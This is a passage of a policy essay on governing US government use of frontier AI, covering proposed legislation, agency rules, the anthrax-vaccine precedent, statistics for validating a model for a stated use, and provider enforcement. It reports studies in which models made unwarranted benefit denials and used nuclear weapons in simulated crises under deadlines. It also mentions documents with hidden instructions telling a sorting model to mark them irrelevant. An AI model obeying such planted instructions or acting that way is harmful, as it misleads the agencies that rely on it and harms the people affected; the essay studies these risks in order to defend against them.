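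Allison-Hope and Levine add that a company that accepts every lawful use by the US government will find it harder to refuse a government whose laws let it persecute its opponents. The accountability argument partly meets this objection because it only covers governments that voters can remove, but the company would still have to decide which governments those are.

The government first replies that the danger isn't real. A March court filing, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, includes a statement that the department has no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". NSPM-11 likewise rules out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". Neither statement answers the objection, which is about legal surveillance. If the Pentagon does not count bulk analysis of purchased records as mass surveillance, it can honour both statements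 and still build the loyalty score.

The better reply is that Congress should close the gap. A ban in Anthropic's contract covers only that company's models. The Pentagon keeps the data, the budget and the legal authority, so it can take the same work to another supplier, as it moved to do in 2026. Congress could restrict the purchase or analysis of the data for every agency and every model, and voters could hold its members responsible for the choice. This is a convincing argument that the rule should come from Congress, but a much weaker reason to make a company drop its objection before Congress has acted. Nguyen writes that the dispute left open who gets to draw the line, and wants Congress to draw it by putting the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into the next defence and intelligence legislation.

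## The case for limits set by legislation and agency rules

The FDA has to approve a drug's label, so neither the maker nor the doctor has the final say on it. Some people want a similar arrangement for government AI, in which Congress, or agencies using powers Congress has given them, would decide which uses of a frontier model are acceptable and what evidence each use needs. This would keep companies from setting limits for an elected government and the Pentagon from writing the rules for its own conduct. The limits would also cover every supplier's models, whereas Anthropic's two bans covered only its own.

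### Who wants public rules, and for what

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) worries most about testing. It says "lawful" is a legal floor that doesn't settle whether the technical safety standards are good enough. It wants the government to adopt models no faster than it can test them. It also thinks a company's red lines are mainly signalling unless enforceable safeguards back them.

Senator Warren wants information first, and in the July letter she asked Hegseth for the full contract language agreed with each of the eight companies. She also asked whether the Pentagon uses AI to analyse bulk data on Americans, including data it buys. Warren sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, which oversees the Pentagon, but still had to ask in a public letter what the contracts contained.

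Brianna Rosen, who runs a technology policy programme at Oxford, thinks contracts are the wrong instrument altogether. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Rosen applies this to OpenAI's safeguards as much as to Anthropic's, because the parties negotiated them quickly and in private, without congressional oversight. Rosen is most concerned about software that suggests targets or supports decisions without being an autonomous weapon. Armed forces already use it in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, but neither law nor policy has properly addressed the harm it may do to civilians. Rosen does not propose a particular statute.

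The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also wants Congress, rather than officials or judges, to set the limits. Its proposals would restrain the government but not AI development. For example, Congress would stop agencies from buying bulk data that they would otherwise need a court's permission to obtain. Cato also says a broad ban on military AI would prohibit useful automation, such as software that warns of a security breach.

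### Approving one deployment at a time

The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, has the most detailed plan. Its paper *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that Congress cannot foresee every design choice that matters in a government AI system, but could judge a particular system put before it. The paper therefore proposes that Congress approve the most sensitive systems individually, much as the Senate confirms senior officials.

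Congress would first pass a law listing "Protected Use Cases" and banning AI from them by default. Agencies could still develop and test systems for those uses, with generous funding so that companies would take part despite the risk of rejection. When a system was ready, the president would send Congress a proposal describing the system, its test results and safeguards, who could use it and for what, and which later changes the agency could make. Congress and the president would negotiate, and Congress would vote on the result as an ordinary bill. The ban would stay in place for every other system. Officials who knowingly broke it, and vendors who knowingly helped them, could face civil and criminal penalties.

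An approved proposal would be an intended-use specification with the force of law. Its list of permitted changes would work much like the change plans the FDA accepts for device software. Congress could allow security fixes in advance and forbid adapting the system to a riskier use.

LawAI goes this far because the executive branch has always depended on people, such as soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse an illegal order or call a journalist and who have reason to fear prosecution. A model that replaced thousands of them might provide none of these checks. If a few systems came to do most of a department's work, their design would matter at least as much as who was chosen to run the department.

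The plan's candidates for protection are all domestic: criminal investigations, prosecutions, and intelligence work and military deployments inside the United States. The plan would also exempt narrow AI systems. It does not list targeting abroad as a candidate, so it would probably not affect Maven.

### White House rules on high-impact AI

More ordinary rules already apply to civilian agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment that states the system's intended purpose and expected benefit. The agency must then monitor the system, train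 its operators and give those affected a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using such systems.

The agency, not the provider, therefore declares the system's purpose and checks the system against it. But an asylum officer who reads a model's summary before deciding could say that the summary was not a principal basis for the decision, much like the officials who fall outside Anthropic's review rule. An agency's own chief AI officer can also waive the requirements. The largest gap is that the memorandum does not cover national security systems.

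In October 2024 President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, which came with a separate framework for governing AI in national security work. The framework banned some uses outright, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or taking humans out of decisions to use nuclear weapons. For other high-impact uses, it required agencies to assess the risks and test the system under realistic conditions. It partly overlapped with Anthropic's surveillance ban, more than a year before the dispute. However, agencies could waive its safeguards, and it left autonomous weapons to the Pentagon's own directive.

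The framework lasted about 19 months. In NSPM-11, the White House rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which evidently includes the framework. Officials had 90 days to write a replacement policy, which had to be consistent with OMB's civilian rules only as far as they thought appropriate. They also had to write a classified annex, so the public may never see some of the new limits.

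*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, treats the change as a loss of protection, while Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) sees two June directives, including NSPM-11, as a turn toward caution. NSPM-11 does require testing and human accountability, but it has no comparable list of forbidden uses. It also creates no right enforceable in court, so a person whom an agency wrongly tracked could not sue under it.

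### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, has lasted longer than either president's rules. It requires weapons to be designed so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The Congressional Research Service explains that this does not mean a person has to control each shot. A commander who understands the surroundings and decides to launch a weapon can satisfy the rule even if the weapon then picks its own targets.

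The Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons normally requires three senior officials to approve a weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before forces use it. The directive also requires realistic testing and expects the weapon to stay within the time and area its commander intended. These requirements resemble a stated use and a validation, but the department writes and applies them itself and can change them.

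The deputy defence secretary can also waive the reviews for an urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised directive for keeping these waivers and for leaving important terms ambiguous. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need an update because people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. NSPM-11 ordered an update, due in early September 2026, but no new version appears to be public.

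Most of what the Pentagon does with frontier models falls outside the directive. It exempts cyber weapons, an exemption that CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted in the earlier version. A weapon that attacks only targets an operator has chosen counts as semi-autonomous and normally does not need the senior review. A language model that ranks 300 possible targets for an officer to approve is not a weapon under these rules, even if the officer approves nearly everything at the top of the list.

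Congress has mostly asked to be told about the directive. Since the 2024 defence act, the Pentagon has had to report any change to it within 30 days. The 2025 act added a yearly report on lethal autonomous weapons, and the 2026 act requires an unclassified notice within 30 days of every waiver. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that the Pentagon has no similar duty to tell Congress when a waiver outlasts its expected term. (The National Defense Authorization Act, or NDAA, is the yearly law that sets defence policy.)

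The 2026 act also came closer to regulating the models themselves. It orders a Pentagon team to write a standard framework for assessing them, with levels based on the risk of the final use, and a process for approving uses. Congress did not set minimum scores for models to meet. The team must assess only "major" systems, which have at least 500 users a year, and can ignore systems still in research or testing. A planning cell of 40 people could therefore use a model to choose targets without the system counting as major.

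### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 uses a concept much like intended use in medicine. It defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as shown by the instructions, sales material and technical documents. The American test for drugs and devices is broader because it can also include a product's design and distribution. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems.

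The provider of a high-risk system must assess its risks under both headings and tell customers how accurate the system is. Customers must follow the provider's instructions. The high-risk list includes many systems for policing, border control, asylum and public benefits. An agency that uses a general-purpose chatbot for one of these purposes can legally become the provider and take on all the provider's duties. This is a sensible answer to the problem of a general workspace, because whoever chooses a use has to justify it.

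The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies them. National security remains the responsibility of the member states. If a police force bought an army's image-analysis tool, the Act would apply to the police force's use of the tool, but the army could keep using it without any stated purpose.

Even the EU AI Act's civilian duties for systems on its high-risk list, due to apply from 2 August 2026, have been delayed. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators agreed on new start dates of 2 December 2027 for listed systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply.

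### The anthrax vaccine

An intended-use rule has bound the US military before. During the 1991 Gulf War, the FDA allowed the Pentagon to give troops, without their consent, products that were not approved for protecting against nerve agents and botulism. Congress responded in 1997 with 10 U.S.C. 1107, which it tightened a year later. The Pentagon must tell service members when it wants them to take an investigational drug or one "unapproved for its applied use", meaning a use that its approved label does not describe. For a drug connected with a particular military operation, only the president can waive the consent requirement, and must do so in writing.

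In 1998 the Pentagon began compulsory vaccination against anthrax, which it feared an enemy would spread through the air. The vaccine had held a federal licence since 1970. The main human study behind it involved workers in mills that processed animal hair, where most infections came through the skin. The study included too few cases of inhaled anthrax to show whether the vaccine prevented that form. In 1996 the manufacturer had applied to add inhaled anthrax to the label, which suggested that the label did not already cover it.

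Six people subject to the programme sued as John and Jane Doe. In Doe v. Rumsfeld, they argued that the Pentagon was using the vaccine for something other than its approved purpose, without consent or a waiver. They did not have to prove that the vaccine was dangerous or useless. On 22 December 2003 Judge Emmet Sullivan of the federal district court in Washington agreed with them and blocked compulsory vaccination. Sullivan wrote that the government could not require troops to "serve as guinea pigs for experimental drugs".

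Eight days later the FDA declared in an order that the licence covered anthrax however a person caught it. Sullivan then lifted the injunction for everyone except the six plaintiffs. But in October 2004 he threw out the FDA's order because the agency had not given the public a proper chance to comment, and he barred the compulsory programme for everyone. The Pentagon would need consent, a presidential waiver, or a valid FDA finding that the vaccine was safe and effective for its intended use.

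President Bush never signed a waiver. In January 2005 the government used a new emergency power to offer the vaccine for inhaled anthrax without full approval, and in April Sullivan allowed volunteers to be vaccinated on those terms. The FDA took public comments and issued a second order in December 2005, with the same conclusion as the first. Two months later a federal appeals court ruled that the second order had ended the injunction. In October 2006 the Pentagon announced that it would make the vaccine compulsory again for some troops, and a later challenge to the FDA's finding failed in 2009.

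The case shows that Congress can limit the armed forces to a product's approved use and that a court will enforce the limit, even during a war. Sullivan had to decide only whether the label covered the use, not judge military strategy or the science of vaccines. The Pentagon could still go ahead, but only after the FDA had examined the evidence in public or the president had taken personal responsibility, which he chose not to do.

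The case is a weaker precedent for targeting or surveillance. Section 1107 protects the people who take the drug, and they knew about it and could sue. A person on a secret watch list usually doesn't know about it and can't sue. The case also depended on a label already approved by an agency outside the Pentagon, and no agency approves labels for frontier models. Even the FDA was only partly independent, since it is also part of the executive branch, and its eight-day turnaround looks more like help for the Pentagon than a fresh study of the evidence.

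### The 2026 bills

Of the bills introduced in 2026, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in the U.S. Senate on 2 June, comes closest to requiring a specification. It covers high-consequence uses, including autonomous weapons, support for lethal targeting, and cyber operations with effects outside the Pentagon's networks. Before deploying a system for these uses, the Pentagon would have to complete realistic tests and document the intended missions, environments, and targets or decisions, along with the system's known limits and failure modes. A senior official would sign the approval, and Congress would normally get 15 days' notice.

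The Pentagon would write this specification. Providers would have to report security breaches and worrying model behaviour that they had not already disclosed, but would not have to declare what their models are for. The bill would therefore close the gap over targeting that Rosen identified, and companies would have no new duty to validate.

It also deals with several of the disputed cases. The Pentagon could not use AI to give a person in the United States a risk score or map that person's associations, which would rule out the "loyalty score" that critics of purchased data fear. However, an exception for activity that federal law expressly authorises appears at the end of the last of the list's six items, so courts might have to decide whether it also covers the other five. The ban would not apply to the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security.

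The bill would allow defensive weapon systems to fire at incoming objects near a staffed base or ship if operators could intervene. Emil Michael's example of a laser protecting a base while its personnel sleep would probably qualify if an operator were awake to supervise it. An automatic counterattack on a missile in space probably would not, because the exception covers only local defence.

A milder proposal has advanced further in Congress. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the 2027 defence act. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the rules largely follow a bill by the Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted. They would put the directive's standard of human judgment into law and specify what it requires,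 including a way to stop the system and records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures and near misses.

The committee's text would forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon but, unlike Gillibrand's bill, would not forbid it from choosing nuclear targets. It is less specific about domestic surveillance than rival Democratic bills. It would also make the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation responsible for checking that systems work in realistic conditions, though the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

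The House passed its version of the defence act in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Basumallik and colleagues compare the two chambers' drafts. The House draft would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require it to identify the commanders responsible for each use of force. The Senate draft sets more detailed standards but does not address waivers, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon could still grant them. Congress had not passed a final version at the start of December.

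### Speed and secrecy

The usual objection is that Congress moves too slowly for a technology that changes every few months, and there is good evidence for it. The assessment framework in the 2026 act is not due until June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. By then, providers will have replaced today's models several times. The same act required a committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026, and three months later there was no public sign of it. Agencies can be slow too. A decade passed between the two versions of Directive 3000.09.

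Section 1107 may be a model for writing a law that does not go out of date so quickly. Congress made one general rule, left the evidence for each drug to the FDA, and let the president make exceptions in emergencies. Five years later, the rule still worked in a dispute over the anthrax vaccine, which it did not mention. A similar AI law could forbid high-consequence uses unless an independent office had approved them based on evidence. Congress would first have to create that office or adequately fund an existing one.

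When a law needs details, Congress can correct them in the yearly defence act. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that the first rules on autonomous weapons expire after one or two years, so that lawmakers would have to review them.

If Congress deadlocked, LawAI's plan would leave a use forbidden, which LawAI concedes could cripple useful government work. Gillibrand's bill would let the Pentagon go ahead once the notice period ended. LawAI's stricter rule makes more sense for domestic surveillance, where a few months' delay usually does little harm and a mistake is hard to undo. For missile defence, notice with a quick emergency exception is safer than waiting for a vote.

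The objection about secrecy is also partly right. Members of Congress can see classified material, but they often cannot get expert help with it. In 2003, after a briefing on the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Cheney that he could not evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it, because the rules prevented him from consulting staff or lawyers.

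As a remedy, LawAI proposes a congressional office of AI specialists, separate from the agencies whose systems they would examine, with security clearances and their own secure computers. Each party would have its own staff there, alongside a shared nonpartisan group. The office would still rely heavily on other people's tests, including the executive branch's, but it could ask why a test left out Dari or night-time images. Congress had a similar office, the Office of Technology Assessment, but stopped funding it in 1995.

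## Whether a general-purpose model can be validated for a stated use

Apollo's failure rates, Gillibrand's approvals and LawAI's votes in Congress would be of little use if nobody could reliably test a frontier model for a particular job. Some researchers doubt that anyone can, because there is no definite standard for measuring a model built for no particular task. They disagree about what governments should do about it.

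### Two conclusions from one premise

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) compares general-purpose models with older programs that do one job, such as scoring loan applicants. A lender can test such a program on past loans with known outcomes, and another tester can reproduce the results. A language model first learns to predict missing words, so there is no comparable set of right answers for the model as a whole. Developers instead measure general abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions. The scores are a poor guide to how well the model will do a real task with a customer's own documents, instructions and staff.

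*From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), which describes a test framework for Amsterdam and other Dutch public bodies, gives the example of a model that scores 88% on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. An official who needs a model to draft letters to residents cannot tell from that score whether the model is suitable.

Wang and colleagues conclude that rules should depend on each application and its consequences. A company that used a model to screen tenants would face different rules from one that used the same model to write children's stories. Wang and colleagues would regulate a model's technical properties, such as the computing power used to train it, only as a last resort against severe risks.

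Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, agree that the model is a poor target for regulation, because much of a system's ability now comes from the software around it. They also object to rules for each use, which they expect to raise customers' costs and discourage them from using AI. They would instead regulate the large developers as companies. This may suit the catastrophic risks they have in mind, but a regulator who inspects a developer's procedures does not learn how well a sorting tool reads Farsi.

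In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue from the history of safety engineering that engineers certify systems against specific requirements, not as safe in general. Aviation regulators, for example, approve a particular aircraft design, and no single test covers all vehicles. Khlaaf and Myers West, who work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue that AI companies instead offer general test scores and the results of trying to provoke harmful answers, neither of which can show that a targeting aid is accurate enough. They conclude that commercial models have not met the standards for safety-critical and defence systems and should get no exemption from them.

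After the Pentagon's July 2025 awards, Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that the four companies' models would probably fail to meet the usual defence thresholds. An agency that accepted this argument would keep the models out of defence work until they met those thresholds.

### One use at a time

The arguments differ less than the conclusions, and neither argument shows that validating a model for one stated use is impossible. Khlaaf and Myers West's aircraft example supports validating a model for one use, because an aircraft's certificate covers a stated design under stated requirements. Wang and colleagues want rules for applications, and someone would have to test those applications too. The practical questions are how much evidence validating one use takes and how long that evidence stays valid.

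The sample specification for a document-sorting tool fixes the languages, users, instructions and model version, so a tester can ignore most of the model's other abilities. Some still matter because, as Khlaaf and Myers West point out, training a model for general tasks adds ways for it to fail. For example, a language model might obey an instruction hidden in a document it is sorting, which an older program that only sorts documents cannot do.

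### How many trials a low failure rate takes

If a tool fails once in every 1,000 uses, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is 0.999^*n*, which drops below 5% at 2,995 trials. A tester who sees no failures in about 3,000 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. As a rule of thumb, the number of failure-free trials needed is 3 divided by the failure rate the tester wants to rule out. A single failure raises the requirement by more than half.

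| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, no failures | Trials needed, one failure | Safety integrity level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 93 | Within level 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | Level 2 begins |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | Level 3 begins |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 47,400 | Level 4 begins |

The last column uses a scale that Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce. Engineers use it for equipment that has to work when someone needs it, such as an emergency shutdown system. It fits a document-sorting tool only loosely, but it gives an idea of what safety engineers mean by "reliable."

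A good tool can fail a test that requires 3,000 trials without a failure. If it fails only once in 2,000 uses on average, it has about a 22% chance of passing, so an agency would do better to plan a larger test that allows a few failures.

The trials also have to be independent, but a model that fails on one document tends to fail on others from the same sender. If a test has *n* documents in groups of *m*, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 to 1, the test is equivalent to roughly *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent trials. With 3,000 documents in groups of 10 and a ρ of 0.2, that is about 1,070. Running one document through the model 3,000 times measures only how consistent the model is on that document.

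Evidence from one setting may not hold in another. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a weapon trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe. It may do badly in the tropics, partly because its developers have repeatedly adjusted it to suit the test sites. An agency that wanted the 1-in-1,000 assurance separately for two languages, each with three kinds of source, would need about 3,000 failure-free trials for each of the six combinations, or about 18,000 in total.

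The sorting tool's limit is much looser, at 5 missed documents in every 100 important ones, so a test on 59 important documents in each language would be enough if the tool missed none. But a tool that really misses 2 in 100 would fail that test seven times in ten. If 2% of incoming documents are important, linguists have to grade about 3,000 random documents in each language to find 59. With two languages and two linguists grading every document, they would do 12,000 readings, which take 1,000 hours at five minutes each. A 1-in-1,000 limit would take about fifty times as long. Running the model is cheap by comparison, so the cost of a test depends mainly on expert reading time.

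### Rare targets and false alarms

A tool can score well on accuracy and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose an agency searches a million messages for the 100 that discuss a planned attack, using a tool with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. The tool finds 99 of the 100, but it also flags 1% of the other 999,900, or about 10,000, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged messages is a true hit. For half the flagged messages to be true hits, specificity would have to reach about 99.99%, and demonstrating that specificity would take testing about 30,000 ordinary messages without a false alarm.

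Whether 10,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on how the agency uses the flagged messages. Analysts who could never have read a million messages can read 10,100. If the agency sent the same list to border officers as a watch list, it could cause trouble for thousands of innocent people. Because the same model with the same error rates can be fit for one use and indefensible for another, there is good reason for a specification to list the decisions the model should not be used for.

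The best recent figures on this kind of work come from lawyers, who search huge collections for documents relevant to a lawsuit. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalyses a law firm's test of a generative AI tool on 45,004 documents from the US opioid litigation. An expert read a random sample of 1,000 and found 73 relevant documents, of which the tool had flagged 64, or 87.7%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 77.9% to 94.2%, so the tool could have missed anywhere from about 6% to 22% of the relevant documents.

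Only 28.6% of the documents the tool flagged were relevant, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 17% of the irrelevant ones. At that rate, in a collection where 1 document in 200 was relevant, about 1 flagged document in 40 would be relevant. But the rate may differ in other collections. Cormack and Grossman note that earlier systems reached a precision of 67% to 88% in a 2009 evaluation where 0.3% to 1.5% of emails were relevant. An agency would have to measure false alarms on documents like its own.

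Cormack and Grossman also trained a much simpler program on 2,000 human decisions. It did about as well as the generative tool and ran in seconds on ordinary hardware. They developed this method, so they have a stake in the comparison. Still, the result is a good reason for an agency to include a simple, fast alternative in any test.

Missed documents stay hidden unless someone looks for them. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) reports that four separate workflows for screening research papers all rejected the same 209 records, 18.5% of the total, and nobody checked them. A later run with GPT-5.4 kept 13 of these, and on a second look two deserved a full reading. Nobody reread the other 196, so more of them may have deserved one. This is why the sorting tool has a daily check of its bottom queue.

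### When the experts disagree

Measuring a failure rate also requires agreement on what counts as a failure. In the opioid documents, the junior lawyers rejected 34% of the documents the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those the junior lawyers accepted. Even a single reviewer who judged the same documents twice was not fully consistent. Cormack and Grossman measured the overlap between that reviewer's two readings, the number of documents accepted in both divided by the number accepted in at least one, at between 60% and 81%.

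For a judgement like this, it is more sensible to require that the tool agree with an expert about as often as a second expert does than to set a 1-in-1,000 failure rate, which would be meaningless. Strict failure rates make sense for parts of the task with a checkable answer, such as whether a summary dropped a "not" or whether the passage it cites is in the original. A specification should separate these parts from the rest and set a different kind of limit for each.

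Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a standard for safety-critical systems, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. They are right about software that distinguishes friend from foe, where someone has to decide how many deaths are tolerable. Their argument is weaker for software that sorts documents, because without it the documents would often go unread.

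### Test results on government tasks

Public tests of frontier models on realistic government work are few and recent. *GeopoliticalQA*, which appeared in October 2026 with 415 reports and 5,525 questions, describes itself as the first benchmark for answering questions from geopolitical and strategic intelligence reports.

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), the most careful military test, came out the same month. It tested 20 models on mission analysis, the step in US military planning where the staff define the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve incomplete and partly contradictory documents, and a total of 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the resulting briefs. Another language model graded the briefs. On a sample of verdicts where most of four trained planners agreed, it matched them 78% of the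 time.

The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Across the models, briefs met 58% of the requirements that a single document stated outright, but only 33% of those that took inference. About 60% of the failures were omissions, which a commander reading a fluent brief would have trouble noticing. Each model averaged three to five serious mistakes per brief, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

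A content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's briefs in mid-sentence, all on two of the ten crises. With those nine excluded, the model scored about as well as Claude Opus 5. Pentagon buyers who worry about refusals could ask for a result like this in a specification, along with the error rates.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human-written briefs for comparison, because a planning team needs a week or more to write one. So nobody knows whether a real staff would do better or worse than 62%. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which developed Defense Llama, a language model for military use, but they published every brief and verdict so others can check them.

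Models show a similar decline in intelligence work on computer attacks as tasks get harder. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) follows the steps analysts take in choosing relevant articles, searching further and then drafting a report. The survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) reports that the models did adequately at sorting 488 articles and got worse at each later step. None reached a standard that analysts would accept on complex attribution (working out who was behind an attack). The models included some of GPT-4's generation, so the result may understate what current ones can do. The order of difficulty will probably change less, and it suggests that the sorting tool is a sensible place to start.

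*Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most useful civilian test, which covers unemployment benefits. The researchers worked with Colorado's labour department, which gave them the guides it uses to train its adjudicators. They wrote 250 questions and left a decisive fact out of 56% of them, so the right answer to those was to ask for more information. Four AI systems received the same legal material. They got 84% to 90% of the complete cases right, but on average they withheld a decision in only 15% of the incomplete ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 denied benefits in 94 of 139 incomplete cases.

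Afane and colleagues then built a system around Sonnet 4.5 that listed the facts the law required, checked which were missing, and reviewed its own check. Overall accuracy rose from 42% to 89% with the same model. An agency that had tested only the plain version would have rejected the model, and one that had seen only the 89% might have trusted it in a system without those steps. This supports validating the whole system rather than the model. Real claims are messier than the test cases, which each had one fact removed, and even at 89% accuracy about one claimant in nine would get a wrong answer.

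*Street-Level AI* (2025) compared models' choices about which households should get public help with the results of points-based rules and the choices of experienced caseworkers. Models without special adaptation matched neither.

### What undoes a validation

A test result applies to the system as it was when tested, and the company may later change the model or its instructions. After xAI's Grok praised Adolf Hitler in July 2025, Khlaaf attributed the behavior to an update of the model's standing instructions rather than a new model. Less dramatic changes can also have large effects. When Afane and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 more careful instructions, it correctly held back on 90% of incomplete cases, up from 30%. Its accuracy on complete cases fell from 85% to 68%.

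Moving a model to smaller hardware also changes it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, tested nine models on 136 anonymised scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, many with a legal trap such as a military target beside a protected building. The leading commercial models mostly complied with the law of war, while small models designed for portable devices violated it at rates approaching 70%. Compressing the models to save memory or removing information from the scenarios also sharply reduced performance. A result for the full-size model on a cloud server would therefore be poor evidence of how a compressed copy would perform in a vehicle.

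The FDA's change plans for device software offer a partial remedy. Carra and colleagues' doubt about using them for language models matters less for a narrow tool. The plan could leave out architecture and require any new version to match the old one on a fixed set of graded documents. Rerunning that test takes little work once linguists have graded the documents. But a company that keeps adjusting its tool to pass the same test will eventually fit the tool to those documents, so the agency should keep them to itself and regularly add new ones.

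A change plan covers only what the company changes, but the conditions of use can change too. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games, using tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of them, but it used them in every game with a deadline. The sample is small, and each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. Still, a tester who had run only the open-ended games would have described the model as cautious.

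The calculation behind the 3,000 trials assumes that future cases will resemble the test cases. Adversaries can break this assumption by adapting to the tool, a problem with no close equivalent in medicine, where a disease such as diabetic retinopathy doesn't change to avoid detection. If a hostile intelligence service switched to slang to get past the sorting tool, the failure rate could rise from 1 in 1,000 to nearly 100% within a week. The service could also hide an instruction in each document telling the model to mark it irrelevant. An agency should therefore pay skilled people to attack the tool, and report how much effort they needed to beat it separately from the ordinary failure rate.

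Reviewers may catch fewer errors as they get used to a tool, even if the model stays the same. Afane and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of commanders who defer to faulty planning advice. Suppose a tool gets 2 summaries in 100 wrong, and reviewers catch 90% of the errors while the tool is new. Two bad summaries in 1,000 get through. If six months of mostly good summaries make the reviewers careless and they catch only half the errors, 10 in 1,000 get through. An agency can measure how many errors reviewers catch by planting known ones, much as airports show security staff images of fake weapons. Afane and colleagues think it also helps if the system lists the missing facts, because people override a machine more readily when it signals doubt.

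### Who could test with classified data

The agency has the documents and the people who can grade them, so it would have to take part in any realistic test. Pistillo and Stix want the Pentagon, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and two federal standards bodies to write the guidance for such tests. But an agency that buys a tool has reasons to want it to pass, and Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that independent assessment has always been a core requirement for military systems. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation could provide that assessment, but Khlaaf said the department had recently cut that office in half.

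The voluntary framework for testing frontier models that the White House finalised in August 2026 covers their hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Its purpose is different from validating a model for a stated use. The government has not published the framework, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

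Colorado's arrangement with Stanford could be a better pattern. The labour department shared its internal guides with outside researchers, who wrote the cases and published the results but not the guides. An intelligence agency could do something similar with a small group of cleared academics or retired analysts. Another option is to use fictional documents, which planners wrote for MA-Bench because real ones are too sensitive. An agency could run a tool on both a fictional set and a classified sample. If the results were close, it could publish the fictional-set results as reasonable evidence of performance on classified material, though it would need to repeat the comparison periodically.

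Linguists would probably be the scarcest resource. An agency wants a sorting tool because it has too few linguists, and the test would take about 1,000 hours of their time before the tool saved any.

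## Whether a provider can enforce a stated use after delivery

A month after a sorting tool passes its test on Farsi documents, the agency can still use it to pick names for a watch list. To prevent this, the provider would have to find out and be able to intervene on a network it does not run. Anthropic could do neither at the Pentagon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's usage policy there was "a purely contractual limit".

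A classified network makes every means of enforcement harder to use, because the customer runs the computers and decides who may see them.

| Means | What it can detect | What it can stop | Who controls it on a classified network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Nothing | Nothing directly, though a breach gives the provider a legal claim | The customer, in practice, because only it knows the facts |
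| Trained refusals | Requests the model recognises as forbidden | One answer at a time | The provider until delivery; after that the agency, which chooses the version |
| Automatic monitoring | Suspicious requests | Nothing in Claude Gov; some requests in commercial Claude | Whoever runs the servers and can read the records |
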